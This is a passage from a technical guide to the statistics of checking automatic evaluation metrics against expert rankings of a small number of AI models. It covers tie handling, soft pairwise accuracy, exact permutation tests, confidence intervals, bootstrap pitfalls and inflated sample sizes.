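The shortcut causes little error here, but breaking the ties arbitrarily would cause much more. If a program ranks tied models in file order, rho is 0.829 when the file is sorted by the experts' scores and 0.486 when it is sorted in the opposite order. Standard statistical functions for Spearman's rho use average ranks for ties, but a home-made script that sorts the scores and numbers the rows may not.

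Ties also split pairwise accuracy into several versions. BLEU orders 10 of the 15 pairs as the experts do, gets 2 wrong and ties 3. Accuracy is 0.667 if a tie counts as an error, 0.767 if it counts as half right, and 0.833 if the analyst drops tied pairs. Kendall's tau has two common versions. Tau-a divides by all the pairs, which gives (10 − 2)/15 = 0.533. Tau-b corrects for ties:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(P - T_x)(P - T_y)}}$$

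Kendall's $\tau_b$ is $(C - D)/\sqrt{(P - T_x)(P - T_y)}$, where $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of pairs that the two rankings put in the same and opposite order, $P$ is the total number of pairs, and $T_x$ and $T_y$ are the numbers of pairs tied in each ranking. Here $\tau_b$ is $8/\sqrt{15 \times 12} = 0.596$. A report should say which version of Kendall's $\tau$ it used and how many pairs were tied.

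The published BLEU scores are rounded to one decimal, so the three models may not be exactly tied. A team should compute its coefficients from unrounded scores, then check how much the coefficients change if it treats nearly equal models as tied, since a difference in BLEU's second decimal over 32 answers is not meaningful.

Removing Mistral Large, which is last in both rankings, affects the result more than any of these choices. Rho falls from 0.70 to 0.45, and Pearson's r from 0.68 to 0.25. Much of the apparent agreement therefore came from BLEU putting the weakest model last. Arnal and colleagues conclude that such word-overlap metrics aren't useful for judging frontier models on this kind of work. The figures fit that conclusion, though six models are too few to prove it. For single answers, the average correlation between BLEU and the experts' scores is only 0.27, which also fits the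 conclusion.

Experts' rankings can contain ties too. In 2013 the WMT organizers tried "fuzzy ranks", which give each system the average rank of all the systems that humans couldn't reliably tell apart from it. If the team's experts had declared A and B tied, and E and F as well, rho would be 0.97 instead of 0.886. Allowing ties is a fair way to avoid penalizing a metric for how it orders models that experts find equally good. But the experts have to declare the ties before anyone sees the metric's ranking, or the team could use them to excuse the metric's errors.

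Ties are common at the item level, but finer scores, which reduce them, don't necessarily improve agreement. In *Eye of Judgement*, by Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025), experts scored seven models' Russian texts on many criteria, mostly on a scale of 0, 1 or 2. If the experts used the three scores equally often, about a third of all pairs would tie. Martynov and colleagues trained two AI judges to give whole-number scores and also made versions that give fractions, which tie far less often. The average rho with the experts didn't improve, at 0.619 with whole numbers and 0.602 with fractions for the smaller judge, and 0.627 and 0.589 for the larger.

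Coarse scores are most likely to mislead when few models are compared. Suppose experts rank five models from first to fifth, and a metric gives the top two a score of 2 and the other three a score of 1. Rho is 0.87, the highest value any metric with only two distinct scores can reach on five models. If the metric gives the fifth model a 2 instead of a 1, rho drops to 0.29. That one-point change shifts the average rank of every model. For single translations, WMT therefore uses a version of pairwise accuracy that also credits a metric for correctly predicting ties.

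### Large gaps and errors at the top

Rho, tau and pairwise accuracy don't account for the difference in quality between the models a metric misorders. In the *EuroExec* table, Fable 5 is 0.37 points ahead of GPT-5.5, which is only 0.10 ahead of Opus 4.8. A metric whose only mistake was swapping Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 would have a rho of 0.943. A metric whose only mistake was swapping GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 would have the same rho, although that mistake is much smaller.

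These coefficients also weight errors at the top and bottom of the ranking equally. The team's metric ranks B first, while the experts ranked A first. A metric that instead swapped C with D and E with F would have the same rho, tau and accuracy. But it would rank A first, so by the experts' ranking it would be better for choosing a model to deploy.

If people will use the metric to choose a single model to deploy, its top pick is the one that matters to them, so the team should also report how far the experts scored that pick below their own top model. In the *EuroExec* table, BLEU ranks Opus 4.8 first, and the experts scored it 0.47 points below Fable 5, their top model. A model picked at random from the six would score 0.55 points below Fable 5 on average. BLEU's pick was therefore hardly better than chance, even though its rho with the experts was 0.70. This result rests on only one choice,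 and adding one more model could change it.

Weighted versions of Kendall's tau count pairs near the top more heavily. They address the same problem, but the result depends on the weights, so the team has to fix them in advance.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

WMT has changed its main coefficient for whole systems three times. It used Spearman's rho from 2007 to 2013, but the organizers disliked that rho penalized a wrong order equally whether two systems were close or far apart, so they switched to Pearson's r in 2014. They moved to pairwise accuracy in 2021, partly because outliers can distort Pearson's r. Thompson and colleagues observe that pairwise accuracy, like rho, ignores the size of differences, and soft pairwise accuracy, which they proposed, replaced it in 2024.

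Soft pairwise accuracy compares how certain the humans and the metric are about each pair of models. It needs scores for individual outputs from both sides. For models $i$ and $j$, a program computes the difference between their average scores. It then swaps the two models' scores on a random selection of items and computes the difference again, typically 1,000 times. The p-value $p_{ij}$ is the share of these shuffles that give $i$ at least as large a lead as it really had. A value near 0 means that $i$ is clearly better, a value near 1 means that $j$ is, and 0.5 means that the scores don't separate them. With $p^h$ from the human scores and $p^m$ from the metric's, the formula for $N$ models is

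$$\text{SPA} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \left|p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}\right|\right)$$

which is the average credit over all pairs. Here are invented values for three models, for the case in which the experts had scored single outputs:

| Pair | Experts' p | Metric's p | Same order? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.40 | 0.55 | no | 0.85 |
| A and C | 0.01 | 0.10 | yes | 0.91 |
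| B and C | 0.02 | 0.04 | yes | 0.98 |

Ordinary pairwise accuracy is 0.67. Soft pairwise accuracy is 0.91, because neither the experts nor the metric clearly separated A from B. If the metric had put B clearly ahead of A (p = 0.97), the credit for that pair would be 0.43 and the total 0.77.

The main practical gain is finer resolution. Pairwise accuracy on six models can take only 16 values, and even 14 systems allow only 92, of which the lower half is of little use because most metrics beat chance. When Thompson and colleagues compared 21 metrics on the English–German systems of WMT 2022, pairwise accuracy gave them just 11 different scores. Five metrics tied at 0.769. Soft pairwise accuracy separated all 21 and spread those five from 0.772 to 0.802. It also raised the number of statistically significant differences between metrics from 108 to 163, out of 210 possible. (*Mind Which Bird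 You Favour* (2026) lists the same coarse resolution among the weaknesses of pairwise accuracy.)

Thompson and colleagues also removed systems at random and found that, in all six datasets, the ranking of the metrics changed less with soft pairwise accuracy than with ordinary pairwise accuracy. They acknowledge that nobody knows the true ranking, so this is evidence that soft pairwise accuracy gives a more stable ranking, but not that the ranking is correct.

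*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) calls soft pairwise accuracy a heuristic, because a p-value measures neither the size of a difference nor the probability that one model is better. Suppose the metric in the example above had put A clearly ahead of B, with a p of 0.01. It would agree with the experts on the order of all three pairs, yet its total would be 0.83, lower than the 0.91 it got with one pair wrong. The lower total is sensible if A and B really are equal. But the experts may have been unsure only because they judged few items or judged them inconsistently, and in that case the coefficient penalizes the metric for being more precise than the experts.

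With enough items, even small real differences push both p-values towards 0 or 1, so soft pairwise accuracy approaches ordinary pairwise accuracy.

Soft pairwise accuracy separates more pairs of metrics than tau or rho, but fewer than Pearson's r. On the same English–German systems, now with 31 metrics, Gao and colleagues counted how many of the 465 pairs of metrics differed significantly. They found 196 under tau, 284 under rho, 306 under soft pairwise accuracy and 355 under r. This doesn't make r the best choice, because a coefficient can separate two metrics sharply just because they scored one outlier differently.

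WMT kept soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems in 2025 and compared it with ordinary pairwise accuracy. According to the *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, the two gave nearly the same scores, at most 0.033 apart in the main comparison. But the soft version sorted the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups, while the ordinary version sorted them into 10. The organizers acknowledge that the method averages scores over single segments, which is technically wrong for BLEU and some other metrics that compute system scores differently. For 2026, WMT (2026) announced a ranking by correlation with human scores, for both whole systems and single segments, but its task description didn't name a coefficient.

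### Choosing a coefficient

Using any of these coefficients assumes that the metric will replace human judges. Gao and colleagues propose a measure for teams that plan to keep some. In their method, people judge a small sample of items, the metric scores a large one, and the team uses the human judgments to correct the metric's bias. The better the metric tracks human judgment item by item, the fewer human judgments the team needs. For each pair of models, they take the difference between the two models' scores on each item, correlate the human differences with the metric's, and square the result. The average over all pairs is the "prediction-powered saving ratio". A ratio of 0.4 means that the team could get equally precise comparisons with about 40% fewer human judgments. Because of the squaring, a metric that consistently runs opposite to human judgment could also get a high ratio, so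 the ratio can't be used to tell whether the metric is safe to use alone.

The right coefficient depends on what people will do with the metric:

| Use of the metric | Coefficient | Human data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a group of models in order | Spearman's rho, with the number of pairs in the wrong order | Ranks |
| Deciding which of two models is better | Pairwise accuracy, overall and for close pairs | Ranks, plus some indication of the gaps |
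| Picking the single best model | Quality lost by following the metric's top choice | Average scores |
| Reading the size of a gain from the metric | Pearson's r with a plot, with and without outliers | Average scores |
| Choosing among several candidate metrics | Soft pairwise accuracy, beside the ordinary version | Scores for single outputs |
| Reducing the number of human judgments | Prediction-powered saving ratio | Scores for single outputs |

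The table omits Kendall's tau only because pairwise accuracy carries the same information and is easier to explain. Readers can understand "the metric agreed with the experts on 13 of 15 pairs" without knowing any statistics.

The team should choose its main coefficient before it compares the rankings. Otherwise it could report the agreement for the same six models as either 0.73 or 0.89, and would be tempted to pick the higher number. It should also print both rankings in full, which takes only two lines for six models. Readers can then compute whichever coefficient they prefer and see which models the metric ranked differently from the experts.

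## What a handful of models can and cannot show

The team's metric has a Spearman's rho of 0.886 with the experts' ranking of six models. A metric unrelated to quality would occasionally produce a ranking similar to the experts' by chance. With so few models, the team can calculate exactly how often that would happen.

### Counting the orderings

If the metric's scores are unrelated to the experts' ranking, every order of the models is equally likely. Six models have 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 possible orders. The exact permutation test counts how many of these orders agree with the experts at least as well as the metric's actual order does.

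For high values of rho, the count is short enough to do by hand:

| Metric's order compared with the experts' | Rho | Number of orders | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One pair of neighbors swapped | 0.943 | 5 | 6 |
| Two separate pairs of neighbors swapped | 0.886 | 6 | 12 |
| Three separate pairs swapped, or one model moved two places | 0.829 | 9 | 21 |

So 12 of the 720 orders, or 1.7%, agree with the experts at least as well as the team's metric. A two-sided test also counts the 12 orders that disagree with the experts at least as strongly, with a rho of −0.886 or lower. That gives a p-value of 24/720 = 0.033, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the metric had also swapped the neighbors C and D, rho would be 0.829 and p would be 42/720 = 0.058, which is no longer significant.

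If only a positive correlation would count as success, a team can argue for using the one-sided p-value, which is half the two-sided one. That is defensible if the team chose the one-sided test in advance, but switching to it after seeing a two-sided p of 0.058 amounts to raising the significance threshold once the result is known.

Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, so even perfect agreement gives a two-sided p of 2/24 = 0.083, and no metric can reach significance at the 0.05 level. With five models, perfect agreement gives 2/120 = 0.017, but swapping two adjacent models lowers rho to 0.9 and raises p to 10/120 = 0.083.

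For rankings without ties, the table gives the smallest rho that is significant at the two-sided 0.05 level and the next lower possible value.

| Models | Possible orders | Smallest significant rho | Next value below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.886 | 0.829 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.786 | 0.750 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.738 | 0.714 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 0.700 | 0.683 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 0.648 | 0.636 |

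The rows for five to seven models follow from the exact counts in *Triangle T(n,v) read by rows*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). The other rows agree with the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*.

### Wrong tables and wrong defaults

Other published tables give different thresholds, and some are wrong. Ramsey (1989) pointed out in *Critical Values for Spearman's Rank Order Correlation* that introductory textbooks contained inaccurate thresholds. The Island Geographer's *Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Significance Table* (2018) gave the 0.05 thresholds as 1.000 for four models, 0.900 for five and 0.829 for six, but the exact two-sided p-values for those correlations are 0.083, 0.083 and 0.058, all above 0.05. For nine models, some tables give 0.683 instead of 0.700, probably because the p-value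 for 0.683 rounds to 0.05.

Software can introduce the same error. SciPy, a widely used Python library, computes its default p-value for Spearman's rho with an approximation that its documentation describes as accurate only above 500 observations. For the team's result, the default gives 0.019 instead of 0.033. For a rho of 0.829, it gives 0.042 instead of 0.058, so the result wrongly appears significant. For perfect agreement on four models, it gives a p-value of 0. The statistics program R does better, with p-values that its documentation, quoted in *simulate spearman*, describes as exact below ten observations.

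The exact test takes only a few lines of Python:

```
from itertools import permutations
from scipy.stats import spearmanr

experts = [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6]
metric = [2, 1, 3, 4, 6, 5]

observed = abs(spearmanr(experts, metric).statistic)
rhos = [abs(spearmanr(experts, order).statistic)
        for order in permutations(metric)]
p = sum(r >= observed - 1e-9 for r in rhos) / len(rhos)   # 0.033
```

Without the tiny tolerance, rounding errors could make the program skip orders that agree exactly as well as the observed one. Checking every order is slow for ten models, but a random sample of 100,000 orders gives nearly the same answer.

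The same program works when there are ties, but the table above doesn't. In the *EuroExec* data, three of the six models tied on BLEU, and rho was 0.698. With that tie, BLEU's ranks can be arranged in 120 distinct ways, 18 of which give a rho at least as far from zero as the observed one. The p-value is therefore 0.15, so it would be unremarkable for a metric that ranked the models at random to agree with the professionals as strongly as BLEU did.

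### How low the true agreement could be

A p-value of 0.033 is evidence only against the hypothesis that the metric's ranking is unrelated to the experts' ranking, and few serious metrics would be unrelated to it. Epoch AI's figures showed that even benchmarks in different categories typically have a rho of 0.68 with each other, which would be significant with ten models. A mathematics test could therefore qualify as a "significantly valid" measure of coding ability.

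It's more useful to ask how low the true agreement could be, meaning the rho the team would find if it tested a very large number of models like these six. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for this value, calculated by a method that would capture it in 95% of repeated studies.

The standard method for calculating a confidence interval for rho uses a transformation that Ronald Fisher introduced for Pearson's r. Rho can't exceed 1, so when the true value is high, an estimate can fall much further below it than it can rise above it. A symmetric interval around 0.886 doesn't account for this and can extend past 1. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale near 1 so that the errors become roughly symmetrical. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) recommends it for rank correlations because it improved the intervals in simulations with small samples and strong correlations.

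For the team's result, the calculation has four steps.

1. Transform rho:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1.886}{0.114} = 1.402$$

2. Compute the standard error on the new scale. The formula comes from Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho^2/2}{n-3}} = \sqrt{\frac{1.392}{3}} = 0.681$$

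3. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction. This gives 1.402 − 1.335 = 0.066 and 1.402 + 1.335 = 2.737.

4. Transform both ends back:

$$\rho = \frac{e^{2z}-1}{e^{2z}+1}$$

The interval runs from 0.07 to 0.99. The metric could be almost perfect or almost useless. The same rho would mean much more if it came from a larger number of models:

| Models | 95% interval for a rho of 0.886 |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.07 to 0.99 |
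| 12 | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.69 to 0.96 |
| 30 | 0.74 to 0.95 |

Small studies can't show that a metric is bad, either. A disappointing rho of 0.6 on six models has an interval from −0.49 to 0.96. By the same approximation, a metric with a true rho of 0.8 would reach the six-model threshold of 0.886 only about a third of the time, so a team that drops a metric because p was 0.06 may be dropping a good one.

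Published intervals have sometimes been far too narrow. Graham and Liu (2016) give an example in *Achieving Accurate Conclusions in Evaluation of Automatic Machine Translation Metrics*. In 2014, WMT reported that BLEU's Pearson correlation with human judgment on five Czech–English systems was 0.909, plus or minus 0.054. Fisher's method gives an interval of 0.14 to 0.99 for the same result. For nine other metrics, the reported interval extended above 1, the maximum possible correlation. The organizers had resampled the human judgments but kept the same five systems, so their intervals reflected uncertainty in the human scores but not the much larger uncertainty from having so few systems.

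### Why the formula is rough at six

Bonett and Wright's formula assumes that both sets of scores would follow a joint normal distribution after stretching or squeezing their scales without changing the order of the scores. Curved relations and skewed scores can therefore be fine, but a set of models in two tight clusters, one strong and one weak, would violate the assumption. The formula also assumes that the true rho is between −0.95 and 0.95 and that the models are independent draws from a larger population. No team picks its models that way, so the population is always a little vague.

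Bonett and Wright tested the formula by simulation, with 20,000 random samples for each setting. Their 95% intervals contained the true rho between 94.0% and 95.8% of the time, close to the intended 95%. But the smallest samples they tried had 20 observations.

The choice of standard error formula hardly matters with 20 models, but it greatly changes the lower confidence limit with six. Bonett and Wright compared their formula with two older ones, by Fieller and colleagues and by Caruso and Cliff. For a rho of 0.886 on 20 models, the three formulas give lower limits of 0.69, 0.72 and 0.72. On six models, they give 0.07, 0.23 and 0.35. All three six-model intervals are wide, but their exact lower limits don't mean much.

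The interval and the exact test can also disagree. With seven to ten models, a rho that just reaches the significance threshold has an interval that includes zero, with a lower bound between −0.03 and −0.06. The exact test is the better guide to whether there is any relation, because it is valid whatever the distribution of the scores. Even so, the interval summarizes the result better, since it also shows how large or small the agreement could be.

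Deutsch and colleagues tested Fisher's method on real summarization data, using Pearson's r. They randomly split the systems and documents in half 1,000 times, computed an interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. It did so 72%, 87% and 85% of the time on three datasets, against their target of 95%. That target is too strict because the correlation in the other half is also a noisy estimate. If both halves are equally noisy, a correct 95% interval should contain the other half's correlation only about 83% of the time. By that standard, Fisher's method did well on the second and third datasets, but its intervals were too narrow on the first.

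The formula fails when the two rankings match exactly, because the transformed value of 1 is infinite. The team can instead find a lower limit by simulating many sets of models from populations with different true correlations. The limit is the lowest true correlation that produces a perfect match at least 2.5% of the time. With four models, a metric unrelated to quality matches perfectly 4.2% of the time (1 in 24), so the lower limit is below zero. This falls to 0.8% with five models, which puts the limit above zero.

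### How many models to plan for

The interval formula also works in reverse. Suppose the team expects a rho of about $\rho$ and wants the lower end of the interval to be at least $L$. Writing $z(\cdot)$ for Fisher's transformation, it needs

$$n = 3 + \left(1+\frac{\rho^2}{2}\right)\left(\frac{1.96}{z(\rho)-z(L)}\right)^2$$

For an expected rho of 0.9 and a lower limit of 0.7, the transformed values are 1.472 and 0.867, which are 0.605 apart. Then $n = 3 + 1.405 \times (1.96/0.605)^2 = 17.8$, so the team needs 18 models. Other combinations give these numbers:

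| Expected rho | Lower limit 0.3 | Lower limit 0.5 | Lower limit 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 19 | 51 | impossible |
| 0.8 | 12 | 20 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 | 18 |

The numbers below 20 are only rough guides, for the reasons above. All of them are also somewhat optimistic, because the observed rho will fall short of the expected one about half the time, and the lower limit will then be too low. A team that must reach a particular limit should add more models or plan for a lower rho.

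Planning only for a significant result would require far fewer models. MRC CBU's *Table of sample sizes required for tests*, from a brain research unit in Cambridge, cites a rule of thumb for Pearson's r that $8/r^2$ observations give at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of $r$. For an $r$ of 0.8, that is 13 models. But with 13 models, the lower end of the interval could be around 0.35. It would take 98 models to show that a rho of 0.8 is unlikely to be below 0.7.

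Bonett and Wright plan for the total width of the interval instead. For an expected rho of 0.8, their table gives 35 observations for a width of 0.3, 72 for a width of 0.2, and 269 for a width of 0.1. For an expected rho of 0.9, it gives 16, 27 and 86 for the same widths. Few expert studies could include 86 models, so few could support a claim that a metric's correlation is "0.90, give or take 0.05".

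A team with a fixed amount of expert time can include more models by having experts rate fewer items per model. Twelve models on 25 items need as many ratings as six models on 50. Using fewer items makes each model's average noisier, so this can go too far, but it's often a good trade. Deutsch and colleagues found that more of the uncertainty in their summarization data came from the choice of systems than from the choice of documents.

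The team can also repeat the validation when new models come out and combine the results. To do this, it averages the transformed correlations, weighting each by its $n-3$, and replaces $n-3$ in the standard error with the sum of those weights. If a second study on six different models also found a rho of 0.886, the combined interval would run from 0.43 to 0.98. That is still wide, but it excludes correlations near zero, which neither study does by itself. The second study has to use new models, since ranking the same six again would mostly show whether the experts are consistent.

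### Why redrawing six models works badly

Many researchers would compute an interval with the bootstrap instead of a formula. A program draws six models at random from the original six, putting each one back before the next draw, and computes rho for the redrawn set. It repeats this at least 1,000 times and uses the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The method requires almost no assumptions about the scores and works well with enough models.

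With six models, the redrawn sets poorly imitate a new study. On average, they contain only four different models. Three or fewer appear in 25% of the sets, and all six appear in only 1.5%. Copies of a model tie with each other in both rankings, so the program mostly measures agreement on three to five models with many ties. It can also draw only 462 different sets, ignoring order. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), a paper on credit ratings with few defaults, notes that 1,000 redraws can all be different only if there are at least seven observations.

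The metric's swap of A and B affects rho in a redrawn set only if the set contains both models, and the same is true of its swap of E and F. As a result, 29% of all possible redraws have a rho of exactly 1, and the upper end of the interval is 1. Only 2.3% of redraws have a rho of 0 or lower, and the next possible value is 0.2. Because 2.3% is just under the 2.5% cutoff, the lower end is 0.2, and the exact bootstrap interval is 0.20 to 1.00. But a program that makes 1,000 random redraws will sometimes give a lower limit of 0.20 and sometimes 0 for the same data.

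If the two rankings had matched perfectly, they would also match perfectly in every usable redraw. The bootstrap interval would then run from 1 to 1, even though six models would still leave doubt about the correlation.

Simulations and theory also point to problems with the bootstrap in small samples. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains that bootstrap distributions tend to be too narrow. For an average, the spread is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, or about 9% at six observations. *Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018) found that bootstrap intervals did worse than classic ones in small samples. *The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015) simulated Spearman's rho on count data and found that bootstrap intervals came close to their stated 95% coverage only from about 50 observations.

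Smoothed bootstraps reduce the problem of ties. *Resampling Procedures with Empirical Beta Copulas* (2019) tested one whose intervals contained the true rho more often than the ordinary bootstrap's and were about as long. It may be worth using with 20 models, but with six it can't supply information about models that nobody tested.

Leaving out one model at a time is simpler and more informative. Rho is 0.90 if the team leaves out A, B, E or F, and 0.80 if it leaves out C or D. So no single model is responsible for the agreement, unlike in the *EuroExec* example, where much of it came from the weakest model. But the range of 0.80 to 0.90 is far too narrow to be a confidence interval, because any two of these sets of five have four models in common.

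### More points from the same models

Since models are scarce, researchers often try to get more data points from the ones they have. The calculations above treat every point as an independent model, so the results then look much more certain.

Suppose the team runs each of its six models at a low and a high reasoning setting and counts the results as 12 models. The experts and the metric both rank the high setting of each model just above the low one, and otherwise their rankings stay the same. Rho is 0.888, almost unchanged, but with $n = 12$ in the formula, the lower end of the interval rises from 0.07 to 0.57. The team has learned that the metric can tell a high setting from a low one, which may be useful, but it has no new evidence about whether the metric ranks A and B correctly. The larger sample only repeats that error several times.

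Versions and settings of the same model should count as separate data points only if the metric is meant to compare them. Even then, the usual confidence interval will probably be too narrow, because the data points are related. If the metric is meant to compare different models, the team should use one setting per model, or at least base the interval on the number of models.

#### Hybrid systems

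Graham and Liu proposed a more ingenious way to increase the number of systems, which was to combine pairs of translation systems into "hybrids". Each hybrid uses one system's translation for some sentences and the other's for the rest. Five systems form ten pairs, and with a test set of 3,000 sentences each pair has $2^{3000}$ possible hybrids. If people have already rated every translation separately on a common scale, the hybrids need no new judgments, because a hybrid's human score is the average rating of its translations.

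Graham and Liu applied this to 12 Spanish–English systems from WMT 2012 and sampled 10,000 hybrids. With the original 12 systems, the interval for the difference in correlation between the best metric, TerrorCat, and the runner-up ran from −0.019 to 0.155, so it wasn't clear which metric was better. With the hybrids, it ran from 0.028 to 0.030. They could separate all but one pair of the 15 metrics they ranked, and ten new samples of 10,000 hybrids all gave the same ranking.

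This precision is misleading about how the metrics would do on other systems. A hybrid that takes about half its sentences from each of two systems will usually score about halfway between them, with both the humans and the metric, so the 10,000 points cluster around the midpoints of the 66 pairs. Pearson's r over all those midpoints is algebraically equal to r over the original 12 systems. This probably explains why the correlations changed so little, from 0.971 to 0.960 for TerrorCat and from 0.741 to 0.744 for BLEU.

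If the 12 systems happen to suit TerrorCat, all 10,000 hybrids will suit it too. The narrow interval shows that TerrorCat beats its rivals on mixtures of these systems. Ten new samples of hybrids can't show more, because they come from the same 12 systems.

Hybrids are even harder to justify for chatbots, because nobody would use a model that answers odd-numbered questions like one chatbot and even-numbered questions like another. The team with models A to F couldn't build them anyway, because it has no ratings of individual outputs. Hybrids could still be useful for checking whether a metric detects small differences in quality, since researchers can vary the mix gradually.

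#### Averages by model and task

A more common way to get extra data points is to split each system's scores by question type. *Evidence-grounded large language models guide perovskite solar cell design and optimization* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, November 2026) did this to validate Scientific Mastery, an automated score for answers to 800 questions about perovskite solar cells. Experts rated 3,200 answers from four AI systems without seeing the systems' names or the automated scores. The questions fall into four groups, such as diagnosing mechanisms and analyzing failures. Chen and colleagues averaged the automated and expert scores for each system in each group, and the correlation across the resulting 16 pairs was rho = 0.729.

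The 16 averages come from only four systems, with four averages each. If they came from 16 independent models, the result would be strong, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.002 and an interval from 0.31 to 0.91. But a system that writes clear, careful answers about mechanisms will probably do so about failures too, and if the automated score overrates its style, the same error will appear in all four of its averages.

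The 16 points also mix agreement about which systems are better with agreement about which groups of questions are harder. Only the first helps someone choose between systems. Suppose the four groups differ so much in difficulty that every system scores higher on an easier group than any system does on a harder one. Even if the metric ranked the four systems in exactly the reverse of the experts' order within each group, rho over the 16 averages would still be 0.88.

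Nothing suggests that the perovskite metric is that bad. It may even rank the systems better than 0.729 implies, since its mismatch with the experts' ratings could come from how hard the groups are. But the groups did differ in difficulty for the other systems that Chen and colleagues tested, and a single correlation over all 16 averages can't separate agreement about the systems from agreement about the groups' difficulty. Their ratings are public, so anyone can compute a correlation over the four systems within each group.

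Chen and colleagues also redrew the 800 questions 10,000 times and recomputed the rankings. Their own system, OpenPerov Flash, came first in 99.84% of the redraws in the experts' rankings and in all of them in the metric's. This is good evidence that Flash would rank above the other three systems on similar questions by either measure. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agreement independently validates the metric, but every redraw used the same four systems. A metric that ranked them at random would have a one-in-four chance of putting the experts' favorite first.

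To test such data fairly, the team should shuffle whole systems. This means keeping each system's four averages together, reassigning these sets to the systems in all 24 possible ways, and counting how many assignments give a correlation at least as high as the real one. Even a one-sided p-value can't be lower than 1/24 = 0.042, and adding more groups of questions doesn't change that.

The same principle applies to intervals when there are many models. *A Weak Temporal Association Between Multi-Week Geomagnetic Activity*, a study of satellite data on plants, had repeated measurements from the same places, so its bootstrap redrew whole map cells with all their measurements instead of single measurements. A validation with 30 models and four groups of questions could redraw whole models in the same way. This wouldn't help with four models, because most redraws would contain only two or three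 different ones.

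## Allowing for noise in the scores and the judgments

Even with many models, the correlation depends on which items and judges the team happened to use. Each model's rank comes from a limited number of judgments, and a new sample could reverse the order of two models that performed similarly.

Suppose experts would give model X an average of 3.6 out of 5 and model Y an average of 3.5 if they could judge an unlimited number of items. The difference between the two models' scores on a single item has a standard deviation of 1.2. Over 50 items, the average difference has a standard error of 1.2/√50 = 0.17, so the experts will rank Y above X in about 28% of studies. In those studies, a metric that correctly ranks X first will seem wrong. With 500 items, this would happen in only 3% of studies.

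Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, describe a case from WMT 2020 in which human judges and most metrics disagreed about which of two translation systems was better. When the organizers repeated the human evaluation, the result agreed with the metrics.

### Redrawing models, items or both

If experts have scored individual outputs, the bootstrap can show how much of the uncertainty comes from the models and how much from the items. Each round resamples the models, the items or both, using the same sample for the human scores and the metric's scores. It then averages each model's scores and recomputes the correlation.

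Deutsch and colleagues tested all three versions with the split-half simulation they used for Fisher's method, on three collections of summaries from 58, 16 and 25 systems respectively. The last three columns show how often a 95% interval from one half contained the correlation in the other half.

| Redrawn | Question it answers | 58 systems | 16 systems | 25 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | What if these models had answered other items? | 58% | 70% | 68% |
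| Models | What if other models had answered these items? | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Both | What if both had been different? | 82% | 98% | 94% |

Deutsch and colleagues recommend redrawing both the models and the items, because those results come closest to 95%. By the fairer standard of about 83% mentioned earlier, redrawing only the models did well, and redrawing both gave intervals that were too wide on two of the three collections. The extra width is probably because the original averages already contain noise from the items, and redrawing the items adds more. Redrawing both is still safer if there are enough models, since it is more likely to overstate the uncertainty than understate it. Redrawing only the items gave intervals that were too narrow by either standard.

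An items-only interval is still right for a company that is choosing among six particular models and only wants to know whether the metric and the experts would still agree about those six on new items. Redrawing the items also works with only six models, while redrawing the models does not, as explained earlier. A team with few models can therefore use the formula to estimate the uncertainty from the models, and redraw the items to see how stable the two rankings are.

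### Why the models matter more than the items

Averaging over more items shrinks a metric's random errors but not its lasting ones, as when it overrates a model's style on every item.

Suppose the lasting errors have a standard deviation of 3 points across models, and the item noise has a standard deviation of 15 points on a single item. Over 100 items, the noise in a model's average shrinks to 1.5 points, which is a variance of 2.25, compared with 9 for the lasting errors. With 1,000 items, the noise variance falls to 0.225, but the variance of the lasting errors is still 9. Only testing other models can show whether lasting errors of this size are typical. Differences in difficulty between items matter even less than the item noise, because a hard item lowers every model's average.

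Intervals for ROUGE-2, the ROUGE variant that counts pairs of words, fit this explanation. Deutsch and colleagues resampled both systems and documents and found a 95% interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for its Kendall's tau on SummEval, which has 16 systems. ROUGE-2 might therefore order anywhere from about a tenth to just over half of the pairs of systems wrongly. The interval was 0.49 to 0.74 on the collection with 58 systems, even though that collection has only 48 documents compared with SummEval's 100. The two collections also differ in other ways, so the number of systems may not explain the whole difference.

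### Reducing the noise in each ranking

Noise in the metric's scores is easy to reduce, since a program can score far more outputs than people can. In their later study, Deutsch and colleagues found that scoring the full test set, instead of only the articles people had judged, cut the variance of the metric scores by about 99%.

When the researchers redrew the items and kept the systems fixed, the intervals for the correlation became 51% narrower on SummEval and 16% narrower on REALSumm. When they redrew both, the intervals shrank by only 14% and 12%, and when they redrew only the systems, by 1% and 6%. Applying the average reduction of 14% to ROUGE-2's interval on SummEval would leave it about 0.8 wide. Scoring the full test set is still worthwhile because it takes little effort, but it can't make up for having few models.

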